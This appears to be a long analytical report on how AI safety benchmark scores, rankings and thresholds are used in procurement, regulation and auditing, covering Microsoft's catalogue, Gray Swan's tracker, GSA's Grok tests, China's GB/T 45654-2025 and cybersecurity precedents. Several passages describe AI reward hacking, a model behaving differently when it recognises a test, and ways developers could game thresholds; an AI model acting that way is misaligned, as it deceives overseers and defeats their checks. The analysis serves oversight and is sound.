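With only two bidders, one always gets 0 and the other 20, even if they differ by a single violation in 4,000 answers. A would need a lead of more than 24 points on quality to win. The OECD's handbook on composite indicators warns that this kind of scaling can widen the gaps between close results. Here it turns a difference that may be noise into 20 points, half as many as the university allows for price.

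Scaling from worst to best also lets a bid with no chance of winning change who wins. Suppose a third supplier offers system C, which costs £110,000, earns 20 points for quality and has a safe rate of 80%. C finishes far behind, but it replaces A as the worst bidder on safety. A's safety points rise from 0 to 19.4, and A now beats B by 91.4 to 91.0, although neither bid has changed. A's supplier could therefore gain by entering a poor product of its own alongside A.

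Public buyers in the European Union normally have to publish the weights of their criteria, but have more freedom over the scaling. In *TNS Dimarso* (2016), the EU's Court of Justice held that a public buyer need not announce its evaluation method in advance, as long as the method does not change the published criteria or their weights. The university's three rules all nominally give safety a weight of 20%, but in practice they make it worth anything from a tenth of a point to 20 points. A supplier who knows only the weights therefore cannot tell how much improving safety would help.

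All three rules start from the overall rate, so none of them takes account of B's weapons result. If the university applied the second rule to a single harm, A would win on weapons by 92.0 to 78.5, and B would win on self-harm by 91.0 to 75.3. The university can defend either choice only if it decides which harm matters most for its students before it sees the bids.

### The safety column in Microsoft's catalogue

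Many buyers choose a model without running a tender. A company adding AI to its software, for example, can pick a model from a cloud provider's catalogue. Microsoft lets users of its Foundry catalogue sort models by quality, safety, throughput and estimated cost. They can view the top ten for each, plot quality against safety, and compare up to three models side by side. According to Verdict, Sarah Bird, Microsoft's head of responsible AI, said the safety ranking would let customers "just directly shop and understand" the models.

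Microsoft bases its safety ranking on HarmBench, one of the five benchmarks in HELM Safety, and uses HarmBench as a "proxy" for how safe a model is. It publishes separate leaderboards for HarmBench's standard requests, contextual requests and requests for copyrighted text. The separation is useful because Stewart and colleagues found that models' results on copyright were only moderately related to their results on the other two.

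Microsoft's guide to its benchmarks explains how the company averages results into its quality index, but gives no formula for combining the three HarmBench results into one safety score. If Microsoft pools all the prompts, a quarter of the score depends on prompts about copyright. HarmBench's seven subject areas include cybercrime, chemical and biological weapons, misinformation and harassment, but not self-harm. The university could therefore sort the catalogue by safety and learn little about self-harm, the harm that worries it most.

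Two other results have their own leaderboards. WMDP tests whether a model has knowledge that could help with biological, chemical or cyber attacks, so a higher score is worse. ToxiGen tests whether a model can recognise hate speech, not whether it writes any. Verdict's report on the announcement described the safety metric as based on these two tests, but Microsoft's documentation now lists HarmBench as the basis. The early report may have been incomplete, but a buyer whose policy requires "a high safety ranking" should check which tests the ranking uses.

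The HarmBench results also come from a setup that many customers won't use. Microsoft sends the requests directly, without jailbreaks, and switches off Foundry's guardrails. A customer's product could therefore be safer than its model's score implies because of the guardrails, or less safe because real attackers use jailbreaks.

Some models are missing from the ranking because Microsoft has not benchmarked everything in the catalogue. A missing score is not evidence that a model is unsafe, but a buyer who looks only at the top ten will not see that model. Microsoft warns that no single open-source benchmark can represent the full safety of a system. That warning is hard to reconcile with a sortable column headed "safety", though Microsoft does give careful buyers the means to look further.

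Sorting is also a crude way to use a score, because it hides the size of the gaps between scores and leaves out the other columns. A chart of quality against safety would show that A and B are almost level on safety, so the university could choose between them on other grounds.

### Gray Swan's separate results

Gray Swan, an AI security startup, launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. The tracker covers 17 benchmarks in nine risk areas, four catastrophic and five general, and has reports on 78 models. Its main page gives no overall safety score. The table shows the three results that the page lists for three recent models. Lower is better in each.

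| Model | Chemical misuse | Biological misuse | Reward hacking | Number of results in the model's report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% | 0.8% | 16 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% | 1.1% | 9 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% | 8.0% | 8 |

The three models come in the same order on all three benchmarks, so a single ranking would have ordered them correctly, but the separate figures also show the size of the gaps. Neon's rate is about twice Astra's on biological misuse and ten times Astra's on reward hacking, which means cheating to complete a task. A company that wants an agent to write software might care a great deal about the gap in reward hacking and hardly at all about the gap in biological misuse.

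Each of these percentages is a summary. The reward-hacking figure is the average of 25 scenarios, so a model could cheat often in a few of them and still have a low average. The chemical and biological figures combine single messages with longer conversations. They give the chance that one attempt breaks the safeguards, but a determined attacker would try more than once. If attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed, at least one of 50 would succeed about 51% of the time against Astra's chemical safeguards and 95% of the time against Neon's. Real attempts are unlikely to be independent, but a buyer should not read 1.4% as the chance that a persistent attacker succeeds.

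The coverage is also uneven. Gray Swan has tested 54 models on chemical misuse but only 20 on reward hacking, and Astra's report has twice as many results as Neon's. A buyer can compare Astra and Neon on eight benchmarks at most.

Other people can still reduce separately published results to a ranking. InternetUA's Ukrainian-language news report *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) says the tracker is meant to help businesses judge the risks of deploying particular models. But its headline and most of its text concern reward hacking, on which models from OpenAI and Anthropic took the first seven places. Someone who read only that report would be left with a ranking based on one benchmark out of 17.

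### What US federal buyers must ask for

The US government is a large enough customer to demand more than a published score. Since 19 October 2026, GSA has had a standard contract clause for buying large language models. The law firm Wiley Rein writes in *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* that the clause covers chatbots, AI agents and office software with a language model as an important feature, if the model handles government data. GSA adopted the clause as a deviation from its existing rules, and formal rulemaking is due to follow.

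The clause mainly protects government data, but it also covers safety. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) quotes its main provisions. The government "reserves the right to conduct automated assessments" of a model for bias, truthfulness, safety and any other factor it chooses. It can suspend use of the model at any time. The contractor has seven days to report any material change that weakens the model's safety guardrails or makes its answers less truthful.

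Wiley Rein adds that contractors must report a material violation of the clause within 72 hours and document their checks on subcontractors. They must also provide guidance and technical help if compliance depends on how the agency sets up the model. Neither account mentions a required benchmark or minimum score. The clause requires documents and notices, and it allows but does not require the government to run its own tests.

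The duty to report changes covers updates made after purchase, which a score at the time of purchase can't. Suppose the university buys A, and an update later makes A behave just like B. A would then fail on weapons prompts more than twice as often, but its overall safe rate would rise, so a contract that required notice only when the overall rate fell would not require the supplier to report the update. A clause like GSA's probably would, because it applies when guardrails weaken, regardless of the overall rate.

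Zava (2026), in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*, recommends that private buyers copy the structure of the clause, which pairs notice of a change with access to the new model and a chance to test it. That seems sensible, but a small buyer such as a university probably has less bargaining power than GSA, so it may not be able to get such terms, and it may have nobody to run the tests.

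The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which sets policy for federal agencies, also relies on tests and documents. In April 2025 it issued memorandum M-25-22 on how agencies acquire AI, which encourages them to test the systems that suppliers propose. A companion memorandum, M-25-21, requires testing before an agency uses "high-impact" AI, such as a system that helps decide who receives a benefit.

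In December 2025, a third memorandum, M-26-04, directed agencies buying language models to obtain an acceptable use policy, guidance for users, a way for users to report problems, and a model, system or data card. It mainly addressed political neutrality and accuracy rather than the harms that safety benchmarks cover. None of the three memoranda sets a minimum safety score. Scores can still reach the buyer through the model card, where the developer usually chooses which ones to include.

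### The GSA's tests of Grok

GSA used more detailed findings in its dealings with xAI, the developer of the chatbot Grok. In August 2025, it left Grok out when it launched USAi, a platform where federal employees can try different AI models. FedScoop reported that GSA was still evaluating Grok 3 and Grok 4. A month later, GSA agreed a deal that let agencies buy Grok for $0.42 per organisation until March 2027, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s Grok AI Cleared for Use Across US Government Agencies* (2025).

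Grok still did not appear on USAi. The Wall Street Journal's *Government Agencies Raise Alarm About Use of Elon Musk’s Grok Chatbot* (2026) cited people familiar with the matter who said the main reason was concern about safety. A GSA team had told senior officials in a report that Grok's failures "reflect a broader tendency toward unsafe compliance in unguarded configurations", meaning that Grok was too willing to do what users asked when nothing outside the model restrained it.

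That finding is more useful to a buyer than a percentage because it identifies the type of failure and the conditions in which it occurs. An agency could respond by adding filters, limiting who uses the model or choosing another one. GSA's response was also more precise than a pass or fail, since it kept Grok off a platform for general use but left agencies free to buy it.

A weakness in one use can be harmless or even helpful in another. According to the Journal, officials judged Grok effective at imitating an adversary, which is useful in war games. A model that goes along with hostile requests might suit that role, though the Journal does not make the connection. Under a single safety score, Grok would have received a lower rating for every use, including war games.

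The case is weaker evidence than it first appears, because the account of GSA's reasons comes from unnamed people and GSA told the Journal only that it had followed its established procedures. Bad publicity may also have influenced the decision, since Grok had posted antisemitic remarks in the summer of 2025. Detailed findings also do not guarantee that a buyer will act on them. Public Citizen's *Federal Officials Are Right to Warn About Grok Safety* criticizes the Pentagon for approving Grok for classified settings even though Pentagon staff had circulated their own memos about its safety.

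### Whether scores change purchases

No published study seems to show that a summary safety score changed what an organisation bought. Microsoft says its leaderboards let developers, compliance teams and governance staff choose models that match the risk they are willing to accept, but this describes the rankings' purpose, not how customers used them. Purchasing figures alone don't show whether a score influenced the choice. The American Bazaar, summarising an investigation by Reuters, reported that Grok appeared in only three of more than 400 federal uses of AI documented in 2025. Safety concerns could explain that, but so could Grok's late arrival on the government's price list or a preference for better models.

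Microsoft could probably find out whether safety scores affect which models its customers choose, because it knows which models they deploy. It could check whether a model's use changed after the safety column appeared, or compare models ranked just inside the top ten with those just outside. Until someone publishes such a comparison, nobody knows whether misleading scores have led to many bad purchases or whether buyers mostly ignore the scores and decide on price and quality.

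### Why buyers want one number

Buyers still have good reasons to want a single score, most obviously to save time. A buyer comparing ten products can't read ten long system cards, and may not have the expertise to judge them. A score can cut the list to three, and mistakes at that stage matter less if the buyer then examines those three properly.

Buyers also need results they can compare across developers. The developers' own system cards don't provide these, but an outside benchmark can, because it puts every model through the same test. This is a strong argument for a common test but a weaker one for a single total score, because a common test can also produce comparable results for each harm category.

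Public buyers have another reason to use a score, because a losing supplier may file a formal challenge, called a bid protest. An official who applied a published formula can show that every bidder was treated the same way, while one who relied on judgement has to explain it. Fear of a challenge may lead officials to use whatever they can calculate, even if it measures the wrong thing.

But a number gives less protection than it seems to. GAO also rules on protests over US federal contracts, and it has held many times that point scores are only guides to a decision. An agency can lose a protest if it compares totals without looking at the strengths and weaknesses behind them. If the university were a federal agency and chose B because of 20 safety points, A's supplier could argue that the difference in safe rates was within the margin of error and that B failed on weapons more than twice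 as often. The university would then need the category results to defend its decision.

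## How regulators and auditors use thresholds and grades

A supplier that misses a legal threshold may lose the right to sell its product at all, whereas scoring badly in a tender loses it only one sale. Suppliers therefore have a strong reason to reach the required number and much less reason to fix anything the number leaves out.

Suppose a regulator requires a safe rate of at least 98% on the university's 4,000-prompt test, which allows 80 violations. System B has 100, 80 of them about weapons. Its supplier could pass by eliminating the other 20 and leaving every weapons violation in place. System A has 120, so its supplier would have to eliminate 40, and could choose them all from hate speech and specialised advice if those were easiest to fix. Under this rule, suppliers have no reason to eliminate more violations once their systems pass.

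Suppliers may do more than the law requires because they fear lawsuits or care about their users. But their safety teams have limited time, and they tend to do the required work first.

### China's standard for generative AI services

China has put thresholds of this kind into a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect on 1 November 2025. *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), from the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China, mainly covers services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people. It builds on TC260-003, a technical document from February 2024 that already contained a question bank and refusal tests (translated in CSET's *Basic Safety Requirements*). The standard is recommended, not compulsory, as the "T" in GB/T indicates, but it supports the filing and registration of AI services, so a failed test could plausibly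 keep a product off the market.

The standard lists 31 risks in five groups and sets a minimum number of test questions for each risk.

| Group | Risks | Examples | Minimum questions per risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violating "socialist core values" | 8 | Inciting subversion of the state, promoting terrorism, promoting obscenity | 50 |
| Discrimination | 9 | By ethnicity, gender or health | 50 |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Infringing intellectual property, disclosing trade secrets | 20 |
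| Violating the rights of others | 7 | Endangering health, defamation, invading privacy | 20 |
| Falling short in sensitive services, such as medical information | 2 | Grossly inaccurate content, unhelpful content | 20 |

The whole bank must contain at least 2,000 questions, and testers must update it at least once a month. They draw at least 1,000 questions at random and have people mark the answers. They also draw at least 1,000 for marking by software, such as keyword filters and classifiers. In both tests, at least 90% of the answers must be free of all 31 risks.

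This pass rate combines all the risks. Suppose a bank of 2,000 questions has only the minimum 20 on endangering someone's physical or mental health, the risk closest to self-harm. A sample of 1,000 would include about ten of them, and a chatbot could fail all ten, plus 90 other questions, and still pass. If it failed every question on nine of the 14 risks that have a 20-question minimum and passed the rest, its expected pass rate would still be 91%. The minimums also affect how much each risk counts, since a risk with 50 questions has two and a half times the weight of one with 20. Their emphasis on political content fits the view of CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, that China's standards reflect its leaders' concern about output the Communist Party finds objectionable.

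The standard sets separate limits for the two kinds of refusal error. It uses one bank of at least 500 questions that a model should refuse and another of at least 500 that it should answer. The second bank covers subjects on which a cautious chatbot might refuse everything, such as China's political system, history, ethnic groups and gender. Testers draw at least 300 questions from each bank. The model must refuse at least 95% of the first set and no more than 5% of the second. It must meet every requirement, so a chatbot that refused everything would fail regardless of its other results.

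If systems A and B performed as they did for the university, both would easily reach the 90% pass rate. Both would also refuse enough harmful requests, assuming that all their safe responses to those requests were refusals. But B would fail overall because it refuses 20% of harmless requests, four times the limit. Its 80 weapons violations would not make it fail, even if the 90% threshold applied to each harm category separately, because B gave safe answers to 92% of the weapons prompts. Separating the categories is therefore not enough if the threshold is too low for the most serious harms.

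Some of the standard's requirements have no numerical threshold. For example, it tells providers to use "technical measures" to make answers more accurate and reliable, but assessors check only that the provider's technical plans include such measures. A company short of time could reasonably focus on its pass rate and do little about accuracy beyond describing measures in its plans. It is unknown whether Chinese developers do this. CSET questions how far they will follow the standards while rushing to release new models.

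### How to pass without becoming safer

A developer can train its model on the kind of questions in the test. The Chinese standard suggests that providers build a bank of questions that elicit risky answers, use it to improve the model and then test the model again. This is sensible and may make the model safer in general, but the provisions on this bank and the official one don't require them to contain different questions. A model could therefore do well on the test because its training included the answers. MLCommons avoids this by keeping AILuminate's official prompts secret.

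Whoever writes the questions can also make the test easier. The standard's minimums add up to 1,130 questions, which leaves 870 of the 2,000 for the tester to distribute. If a provider filled those 870 places with questions its model never fails, the model could fail almost 18% of the other 1,130 and still score 90% overall.

Repeated attempts also make a threshold easier to pass. A chatbot with a true pass rate of 89% would reach 90% by luck in about one in six samples of 1,000 test items. If its provider could draw a new sample after each failure, the chatbot would have about an even chance of passing within four attempts.

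A provider may also have some choice about what to measure. The standard bars training data from any source in which more than 5% of the content is illegal or "unhealthy". A source can be a single website or a company that supplies data from many websites. A website with 8% such content would fail on its own, but a supplier that combined it with an equally large website at 2% would average 5% and pass.

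The most serious form of gaming is to behave well only during the test. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that recognised official emissions tests and reduced pollution only while they ran. In 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency said the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted level of nitrogen oxides on the road. An AI model that recognises a test could also behave differently during it, even if nobody planned that.

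Regulators can hide a test to make it harder to game, and the US government has hidden the threshold as well. Executive Order 14409, from June 2026, set up a classified benchmark that measures how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks, not how safely they behave. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), the government asks participating developers for up to 30 days' access to any model that meets the threshold, before they release it to selected partners. In August, Wang's *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (2026) reported that the White House had disclosed neither the framework nor its metrics. The White House later declined to give key documents to a nonprofit that had sued for them, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing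 Framework*.

Keeping a threshold secret makes it harder for developers to target, but it also prevents outsiders from checking whether officials apply it equally. The Federation of American Scientists objects that the director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. It proposes that federally funded research centres, which don't depend on AI developers for money, act as independent assessors.

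### How the US government stopped ranking software flaws by score

Cybersecurity has the closest precedent for a safety score with legal force. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates software flaws from 0 to 10, where 7.0 to 8.9 is "high" and 9.0 or more is "critical". In the simplest case, version 3.1 calculates the base score as follows:

Base score = impact + exploitability, rounded up to one decimal place, with a maximum of 10

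Impact depends on how far an attacker could read data, change it or make the system unavailable. Exploitability depends on how easily the attacker could use the flaw. The formula converts ordered levels such as "low" and "high" into numbers, which creates the same difficulty as other arithmetic on severity levels. It can also give different harms the same score. A flaw that lets anyone on the internet read all of a system's data can score 7.5, and so can one that only lets them crash it.

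In 2019, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) used these scores to set deadlines for fixing flaws. Its Binding Operational Directive (BOD) 19-02 applied to flaws that CISA's scans found on the internet-facing systems of US civilian agencies. Agencies had 15 days to fix a critical flaw and 30 days to fix a high one. The high grade started at 7.0, so a flaw that scored 6.9 had no deadline under the directive.

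#### The evidence against the score

CISA changed its priorities in November 2021 with *BOD 22-01*, which points out that the base score doesn't reflect whether attackers are using a flaw. Attackers had used fewer than 4% of all known flaws. Many flaws rated critical were so complex that nobody had seen an attack on them outside a laboratory. Some of the most damaging attacks included flaws rated medium or low, because attackers used a minor flaw to get in and others to gain more control.

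Agencies that relied on the score therefore pursued too many flaws and still missed some dangerous ones. Slides in CISA's *Binding Operational Directive 22-01* count 56,342 critical and high flaws in July 2022 and 787 that CISA had listed as exploited, a ratio of about 72 to 1. The larger figure covers all published flaws, many of which were probably in software that no agency used, so it overstates the agencies' workload. But the ratio shows that a high score was a poor guide to which flaws attackers would exploit.

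The deadlines were also too long for the flaws that attackers used. Attackers were using half of these within two days of disclosure and three quarters within 28 days, so an agency that took the full 30 days to fix a high-rated one would usually have been too late.

BOD 22-01 created a catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities. CISA adds a flaw if it has an official identifier, reliable evidence of attacks and a clear remedy. Agencies normally had two weeks to fix a listed flaw, or six months if its identifier dated from before 2021. A flaw can enter the catalogue only after someone has been attacked, and two weeks was still too slow for many of the flaws in it. SecurityWeek notes that agencies faced no penalty for missing a deadline. BOD 19-02 also stayed in force, so the catalogue added to security teams' work, according to Flashpoint's *CISA's BOD 22-01 Update*. Flashpoint sells vulnerability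 data, but this point follows from the directives.

#### From a score to a set of questions

CISA advised organisations not to rely on the catalogue alone and to combine it with a method such as Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC). SSVC replaces the score with a decision tree. In CISA's version, an analyst answers these questions about a flaw:

- Is anyone exploiting it, or has anyone published a way to do so?
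- Can an attacker automate the attack?
- Would the attacker gain partial or total control?
- How much would an attack disrupt the organisation's essential work or harm the public?

The answers lead to one of four decisions: Track, Track* (watch more closely), Attend or Act. If attackers are already exploiting a flaw, can automate the attack and would gain total control of an essential system, the decision is Act. If every answer is the mildest available, the decision is Track. The designers still had to judge how urgent each combination is, but they did not have to decide how many points of exploitability make up for a point of impact.

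In June 2026, CISA made a simplified version of this approach compulsory. *BOD 26-04* (2026) revokes and replaces both earlier directives, ExecutiveGov reported. It sets deadlines according to four facts: whether the affected system is publicly exposed, whether the flaw is in the catalogue, whether an attacker can fully automate the attack, and whether the attacker would gain total or partial control. These give 16 possible combinations. CISA (2026) describes the aim as fixing high-risk flaws quickly while deferring work on lower-risk ones. The directive also requires agencies in some cases to check whether an attacker got in before the repair.

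Agencies must meet the new deadlines by 7 December 2026, 180 days after the directive was issued. FedRAMP (2026), the programme that approves cloud services for federal use, makes matching rules mandatory on the same date.

Agencies need more information to apply the new rule than to apply a score. VulnCheck, which sells such information, says only 45.8% of published flaws have SSVC data, so agencies must assess many of the rest themselves. CISA also gave up some of SSVC's detail to make the rule easier to enforce. Securin, another security company, explains that the directive replaces the question about an organisation's circumstances with one about whether a system is reachable from the internet. Agencies can answer that consistently, but a payroll system and an emergency-call system with the same flaw and exposure now have the same deadline.

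AI regulators would find this change harder to copy, because they have no comparable catalogue of failures that have hurt people. Like a CVSS score, a violation rate doesn't show which failures people exploit. To find out, regulators would need reliable reports of harm from products in use.

### Credit ratings in US financial rules

Financial regulators made a similar reversal with credit ratings, the letter grades that private agencies give to bonds and other debts. US rules began using these grades in the 1930s to restrict what banks could buy, and from 1975 the Securities and Exchange Commission used them to decide how much capital brokers had to hold. A high grade therefore had legal value of its own, and the issuers who benefited usually paid the agencies that awarded it. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks structured mortgage securities so that large parts would earn the top grade,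 and the agencies later downgraded many of these. Section 939A of the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 ordered federal agencies to replace credit ratings in their rules with other standards of creditworthiness. Investors could still use ratings, but banks could no longer satisfy those rules by pointing to a grade and had to do more of the analysis themselves, which is harder for small banks than for large ones.

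### When a bright line works

Regulators have good reasons to want a fixed threshold, which lawyers call a bright line. A company can find out before launch whether its product will pass. Officials have less freedom to favour one company over another. Comparing a result with a number also takes far less work than writing and defending a judgement on every product.

The first two advantages come from having a fixed rule and do not require a single score. BOD 26-04 uses four criteria with 16 combinations, and CyberScoop quotes CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, as saying that its clear criteria improve "transparency, predictability and agencies' resource planning". China's separate limits on the two kinds of refusal are as predictable as one limit on their average would be, and they treat companies as equally.

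A better argument for pooling is that separate thresholds need many more questions. Suppose China applied its 90% threshold to each risk separately and tested 14 of the risks with 20 questions each. A chatbot that truly failed 5% of the time on every risk would have about an 8% chance of failing three or more of the 20 questions on any given risk. If the results were independent, it would have about a two-in-three chance of failing at least one of the 14 tests, even though its true failure rate was half what the rule allowed. A regulator could avoid this by asking hundreds of questions about each risk, but people would have to mark thousands of answers. With a limited budget, it makes more sense to set separate thresholds for a few grave harms and pool the rest.

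The legal blood alcohol limit for drivers shows when a single threshold works well. Blood alcohol is closely related to the danger, drivers can hardly lower it except by drinking less or waiting, and driving carefully doesn't excuse exceeding the limit. A safe rate pooled across types of harm does worse on all three counts. It leaves out severity and real use, developers can raise it by training on similar questions, and good results on hate speech can offset bad ones on weapons. A threshold for one well-defined harm, tested with secret questions, is closer to the alcohol limit.

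A fixed threshold is also easier to defend when a mistake does little harm, for example when a low score only triggers an inspection and the inspectors can correct the error.

### What a pass, a grade and an opinion commit an auditor to

An auditor who reports a pass takes responsibility for a narrow claim. If the auditor certifies that system B achieved a safe rate of at least 97% on the university's test, the auditor must be sure that the tester used the right product, followed the method and counted correctly. Whoever chose the 97% threshold remains responsible for whether it is safe enough.

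If the auditor certifies a grade of "Good", the factual claim is only slightly wider, because it also covers the cut-offs and the reference system. But readers will probably take "Good" as the auditor's own view of the product. An auditor who doesn't hold that view should say that the grade follows from the benchmark's rules.

An auditor who gives a reasoned opinion that B is suitable for students, rather than just a pass, has to explain which uses the opinion covers, what evidence supports it and what could change it. The auditor can't ignore the 80 weapons violations just because the total is acceptable. This makes the opinion more useful to the university, but also more expensive, harder to compare with another auditor's and easier to challenge in court. Auditors therefore have their own reasons to prefer issuing a pass to writing an opinion.

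A financial auditor gives an overall opinion on whether a company's accounts are fairly presented. The opinion can be clean, qualified or adverse, or the auditor can decline to give one. Most large companies get a clean opinion, so for years investors learned little from the standard report. In 2017, the US audit regulator adopted a rule that kept the overall opinion but required auditors of most public companies to also describe the matters that had involved especially difficult judgements. An auditor of AI systems could likewise give an overall verdict and explain the weakest results behind it.

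### The White House Accord's outside audits

It is not yet clear which of these the auditors of the largest US AI companies will provide. In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a voluntary accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The accord had no deadlines until December, when the companies agreed to those listed in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026).

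| Due by | What each company agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up its own model-safety team, engage an outside auditor, and publish a plan with dates for technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum internal standards for the controls, and try to convene independent board members to check compliance |

The companies must hire their auditors a month before the minimum standards are due, but Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The standards are also internal, so if each company writes its own, six auditors could report six passes that mean different things, and a company with demanding standards could look worse than one with lax standards. A reasoned opinion would be more informative because it could describe both the standards and the company's compliance with them.

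The companies choose and presumably pay their auditors, much as bond issuers paid the credit-rating agencies. People in the auditing business have already called for rules. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who audits the AI auditors and calls the lack of an answer a loophole in the accord. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) argues that a credible market would protect careful auditors from competitors who undercut them. Both pieces come from people whose firms could gain from strict rules, which would exclude cheaper rivals. The concern is still reasonable, because a company that only has to hire an auditor has little reason to hire a demanding one.

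### What NIST's new platform will publish

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) could give auditors and regulators independent test results. In July 2026 it launched AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), a platform that tests AI models on data their developers can't see. NIST (2026) mentions no overall grade in its plan for a public leaderboard, which will show each model's scores with the dataset, task, metric and measures of uncertainty. Readers should therefore be able to see what each number measures and whether a gap between two models is larger than chance would explain.

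AITE does not yet provide evidence about the harms that safety scores cover. Defense One's *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (2026) describes AITE as focused on safety analysis, but the platform's first three tests concern quantum dots (tiny semiconductor devices), genomics data and events in videos. It launched with results from one model. NIST intends to add hundreds of tests, and outside organisations can propose them, so they could propose one on self-harm or weapons.

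A regulator would need to be careful about turning a score into a threshold. NIST's *FAQs* warn that results on the current tasks should not be expected to carry over to new data and tasks. They also say that NIST does not endorse any product it tests, so a developer that advertised a high place on the leaderboard as government approval would be contradicting NIST.

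## What existing standards ask to be reported separately

Several published standards already call for developers to break down the test results they report. None of the main ones requires or forbids an overall safety score. They differ in how they divide the results, and most let the developer decide how finely to do so.

### How the main documents divide results

In *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019), Margaret Mitchell and colleagues introduced the model card, which asks developers to report results separately for each "factor" and for combinations of factors, with confidence intervals where possible. Factors include groups of people, the equipment that captured the data and the conditions of use. One example is a model that detects smiles in photographs. Its "smiling" labels were wrong much more often for older men than for other groups, which a single accuracy figure would have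 hidden.

Factors describe whom a model serves and in what conditions, not what kind of harm it causes. If system B's developer followed the proposal, its card could report a violation rate for each language and age group but still combine weapons and hate speech violations in each rate. A breakdown by factor would, however, show whether a model refused people of some nationalities more often than others, which a breakdown by harm category would not.

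In practice, model cards often leave the factors out. *Model Cards Revisited* (Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej, 2025) examined ten cards, five from a group that earlier studies had praised and five for models that were popular in early 2025. All ten covered the quality of training or evaluation, and six assessed the risks of using the model, but descriptions of factors were scarce.

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, published in 2023, is a voluntary guide for organisations that build or use AI. It lists seven characteristics to assess, including safety, security, privacy and fairness. A 2024 profile for generative AI adds 12 risks. Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons have their own entry, but self-harm shares one with violent and hateful content. An organisation could therefore follow the profile and still merge two of the university's four harm categories. The framework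 also calls for measures of uncertainty and a record of the risks that the organisation does not measure. A safety score can't replace that record, because untested harms don't affect the score.

NIST's newer guidance is more about how to run tests. In January 2026, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced AI 800-2, a draft that covers choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results. The draft recommends confidence intervals or standard errors and suitably qualified claims, according to ExecutiveGov. NIST took comments until 31 March and does not appear to have published a final version. The draft focuses on what models can do, although many of its practices also suit tests of how they behave. AI 800-3, a NIST report from February, offers statistical models for estimating uncertainty in benchmark results,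 which NIST considers relevant to people who buy AI.

The international standards bodies ISO and IEC have two relevant standards. One, ISO/IEC 25059, is a quality model for AI systems (ISO/IEC, 2023), a list of characteristics against which an organisation can check whether its requirements are complete. It extends an older list for software with six additions, including robustness and transparency. It also changes the definition of correctness, because AI systems "do not usually provide functional correctness in all observed circumstances" (quoted in arc42, *ISO/IEC 25059*). Harm to people comes mainly under "freedom from risk", so A's self-harm results and B's weapons results would probably share a heading. ISO is preparing a second edition.

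ISO/IEC 42001, also from 2023, covers how an organisation manages AI. The organisation must assess the likelihood and consequences of its AI risks and set criteria for which ones it will accept. An auditor can certify that it meets these requirements. The certificate applies to the organisation's processes, so a company could hold one and sell both A and B.

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) has a safety and security chapter for providers of general-purpose AI models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones. In a statement on the Future of Life Institute's AI Act website, the experts who led the drafting call the Code a "voluntary tool" for complying with the EU's AI Act. The Act's duties bind these providers whether or not they sign the Code.

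The table compares these documents. It also includes AI 300-1, a draft NIST template for public documentation.

| Document | What it separates | Overall score | Who sets any weights | Uncertainty | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model card proposal | Groups, equipment and conditions of use | Allowed | Developer | Confidence intervals where possible | No |
| NIST framework and generative AI profile | Seven characteristics and 12 risks | Not required | Organisation using it | Recommended | No |
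| NIST AI 800-2 (draft) | No fixed list, since the evaluator chooses benchmarks to suit the objective | Not required | Evaluator | Recommended | No |
| NIST AI 300-1 (draft) | Methods, results, limitations and risk analyses | Allowed | Developer | Optional | No |
| ISO/IEC 25059 | Quality characteristics, such as reliability and security | Not required | Organisation using it | Not required | Only through a contract or law |
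| ISO/IEC 42001 | Risks that the organisation identifies | Not required | Organisation using it | No set form | Only through a contract, law or certification |
| EU Code, safety chapter | Each systemic risk | A judgement on overall risk, but no score | Provider | Required, in explanations and safety margins | Signing is voluntary, but the AI Act binds |

None of these documents sets common weights or tests, so two suppliers could follow the same document and still publish results that the university can't compare. AILuminate's grades for each hazard avoid this problem.

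### An EU model report for system B

If system B runs on a model with systemic risk and the model's provider has signed the Code, the provider must write a "model report" for the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, the provider submits the report before release and updates it as risks change.

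The provider first describes the model, its training, its versions and its expected uses. It must also explain how it intends the model to behave, a requirement that GovAI's *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* traces to Measure 7.1 of the chapter. This explanation includes the topics on which the model should refuse instructions. If weapons are among these topics, the AI Office can compare B's 80 weapons violations with the behavior the provider intended.

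Every provider has to consider four systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over the model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The provider must also look for others, but they count only if they could do harm on a large scale. Hate speech, poor specialised advice and self-harm might not qualify, so the report could leave out self-harm, the harm that worries the university most.

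The provider then estimates the probability and severity of each risk. The Code accepts numbers, words such as "moderate", or a risk matrix. Cox showed that a matrix can rank two risks in the wrong order. But a provider that judges each risk separately can't use a low rating for manipulation to offset a high one for weapons.

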